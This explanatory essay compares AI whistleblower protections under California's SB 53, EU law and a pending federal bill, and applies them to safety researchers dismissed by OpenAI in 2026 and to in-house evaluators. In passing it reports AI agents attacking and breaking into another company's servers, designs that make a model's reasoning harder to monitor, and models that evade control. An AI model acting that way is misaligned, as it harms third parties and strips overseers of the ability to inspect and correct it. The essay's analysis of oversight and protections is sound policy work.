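California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who make certain reports and from using contracts or policies to prevent those reports.

The section protects "covered employees", which the law defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Early drafts also covered contractors, board members and all other employees, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. A pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon might not be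 covered.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report violations of its other rules, such as a large developer's duty to follow its own published safety framework. It also protects those who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would seem not to qualify, whereas New York protects reports of significant danger to even one person.

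A researcher can take a report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress. The law also doesn't explicitly protect someone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and show the reports to directors and officers every quarter. A covered employee acting in good faith can use this channel, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" there is a danger. The evaluator with three odd transcripts out of 500 could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if her employer identified and dismissed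 her.

An older California law protects employees whom SB 53's whistleblower rules don't cover. It applies in any industry to employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 expanded what they can report by making it illegal for large developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Neither law protects contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models.

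The strongest part of SB 53 is its rule on proof. Retaliation is difficult to prove because an employer can usually offer another reason. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Under SB 53, an employee need only show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

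A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and it must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. If the researcher wins, the court can make the developer pay her legal fees. The state's own penalty, at most $10,000 per violation, is a much weaker deterrent than a private lawsuit for damages. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the law's threshold for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes.

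### European law and the bill in Congress

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects many more kinds of people, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and anyone who helps a person make a report. It covers breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety and data protection, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. A researcher could use it to report that her company had skipped a risk assessment the act requires, but not to report a danger when no rule had been broken, as a covered employee in California could.

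European law can also protect someone who goes public. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy lists the main circumstances: she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or she reasonably fears that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This protection is similar to the fourth principle in the "Right to Warn" letter.

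The EU's whistleblower directive would probably do little for a researcher who works in San Francisco for an American company. It doesn't cover staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, because Britain has left the EU. They rely on British law, which protects some reports that a person's health or safety is in danger.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

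The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law, only that they acted in good faith.

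A worker who faced retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department failed to act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Whether a court counted unvested shares as pay would matter a great deal to researchers who fear losing shares.

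If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill has supporters in both parties. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable models, would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That could weaken California's existing protections, depending on whether the final wording preserves SB 53's whistleblower section.

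Anthropic's staff gained some federal protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. The act might now protect a researcher who reports her belief that Anthropic lied to investors about a model's safety, but it would not protect her for reporting a dangerous model that the company had described honestly.

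### The October dismissals as a test case

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it dismissed around the start of October 2026 mishandled sensitive information, and they deny it. We can ask which of their conversations the law would protect without deciding whose account is right.

All three worked on safety, and Tomek Korbak was helping to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, so they had a good chance of counting as covered employees under SB 53. If they were covered, their protection depends on whom they told and what they said. The table applies the laws now in force to the kinds of disclosure at issue. The last two rows are hypothetical, since nobody has shown that any of the three went to a journalist or a government authority before the dismissals.

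| Disclosure | SB 53's catastrophic-risk rule | California's general law | EU directive, if it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning a senior executive about designs that hide a model's reasoning | Yes, if the danger is specific and catastrophic | Only if it reports a violation of law | Only if it reports a breach of EU law |
| Discussing the same concern with METR or Ryan Greenblatt | No | No | Doubtful |
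| Giving information to a journalist | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | In limited circumstances |
| Reporting a danger to a government authority | Yes, if the danger is specific and catastrophic | Only if it reports a violation of law | Only if it reports a breach of EU law |

Mikita Balesni discussed his proposal on monitorability with a senior executive and a board member. Under SB 53, an executive with authority over him would be a proper recipient for a protected disclosure, and a director might be. It is less certain that what he said would qualify, because he would need reasonable cause to believe that the designs posed a specific and substantial danger. That is harder to show for a future model than for agents that have already broken into another company's servers.

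The law does not cover conversations with METR, however serious the danger, because METR is a private nonprofit. The federal bill would probably not have covered them either, because it is aimed at disclosures to the government. Korbak's better argument is that OpenAI had made him its main technical contact for METR, but that concerns what his employer authorised, not whistleblowing. These laws are even less relevant to Jasmine Wang's case, because OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email, which is not a disclosure.

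SB 53 could still matter if one of the researchers had made a protected report internally and then broken a rule when talking to an outsider. If the researcher showed that the report contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed someone less critical of the company for the same conduct. Its records of how it treated other people who used Signal would then be important evidence. A researcher in California can therefore improve her legal position by sending her manager a written concern before discussing it with an evaluator.

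### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work on site at an AI company could give researchers a second way to raise concerns. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. A researcher could mention a strange result to an evaluator without filing a complaint or contacting a government. The evaluator would also be more likely to understand the result than a lawyer in the attorney general's office.

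In October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access", including office space, hardware, and internal tools and systems, according to a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times. Anthropic also told its employees that they should share information with METR, except for certain categories. Because they have this permission in advance, employees don't have to guess whether they can discuss subjects outside those categories.

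However, the company grants this permission and can withdraw it. If Anthropic punished someone for what she told METR, SB 53 would protect her only if she had also told one of the recipients the law lists. LawAI adds that the law doesn't protect evaluation organisations from retaliation. An evaluator who published an unwelcome finding could lose access to the next model.

The categories Anthropic excluded include "model architectures", the subject of the dispute over monitorability at OpenAI. METR could still test how well a finished model solves problems without writing down its reasoning, as independent testers did with GPT-6 Astra. But an Anthropic employee could not warn METR that engineers were planning to make the next model's reasoning harder to read, when changing course would be easiest.

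A company could narrow the exclusion by disclosing how a design affects oversight without disclosing how it works. OpenAI's chief scientist came close to this when he publicly compared Astra's sequential computation with GPT-4's. Evaluators would need access to the design to check such a comparison.

OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research shows another limit. METR said the company had redacted some of its findings, and outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction removed a detail that would help an attacker or a result that would embarrass the company. Amodei's September terms would allow redactions of the first kind and forbid the second, but someone other than the company has to check. For each redaction, METR could state whether it agrees that the material was sensitive and whether restoring it would change METR's conclusions.

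### Secrecy and rules of contact

The companies have good reasons to limit what evaluators and employees may share. A competitor or a foreign government that learned the design of a leading model could copy it, perhaps with fewer safeguards, and the company couldn't make the design secret again. The risk grows with each person who knows a secret. If each of 20 evaluators independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a design in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Some secrecy also serves safety, since a full account of how a company monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring.

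In their letter, which Financial Express quotes, the dismissed researchers say they want written rules on outside contact because "fear and unclear rules" now hold back safety work and weaken outside scrutiny. They do not ask OpenAI to give up its trade secrets. They say OpenAI was developing its procedures for the Hugging Face investigation in real time, and that Balesni checked with his managers throughout.

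OpenAI calls its existing policies "clear", and on some points they arguably are. Its January policy lists the use of non-approved communication channels and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee could reasonably conclude that she should not discuss company business on Signal, but she could not tell which conversations with METR were authorised, or whether permission to discuss a proposal once also covered a follow-up question a week later. The policy also invites staff to report misconduct to Global Security Investigations, the team that questioned the three researchers about the leak. Someone worried about her own contact with an evaluator might hesitate to ask that team for advice.

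Written rules could make matters worse if lawyers drafted them as narrowly as possible. The researchers valued OpenAI's former informal openness, and a short list of permitted subjects could be more restrictive. A list also can't cover an incident as unusual as the attack on Hugging Face. A company could address this by naming someone outside the security team who must give written answers within a day to questions about contact with evaluators. An employee who received approval could later show that the conversation was authorised. If she was refused, she could still report the danger to the attorney general, provided she had reasonable cause to think it catastrophic.
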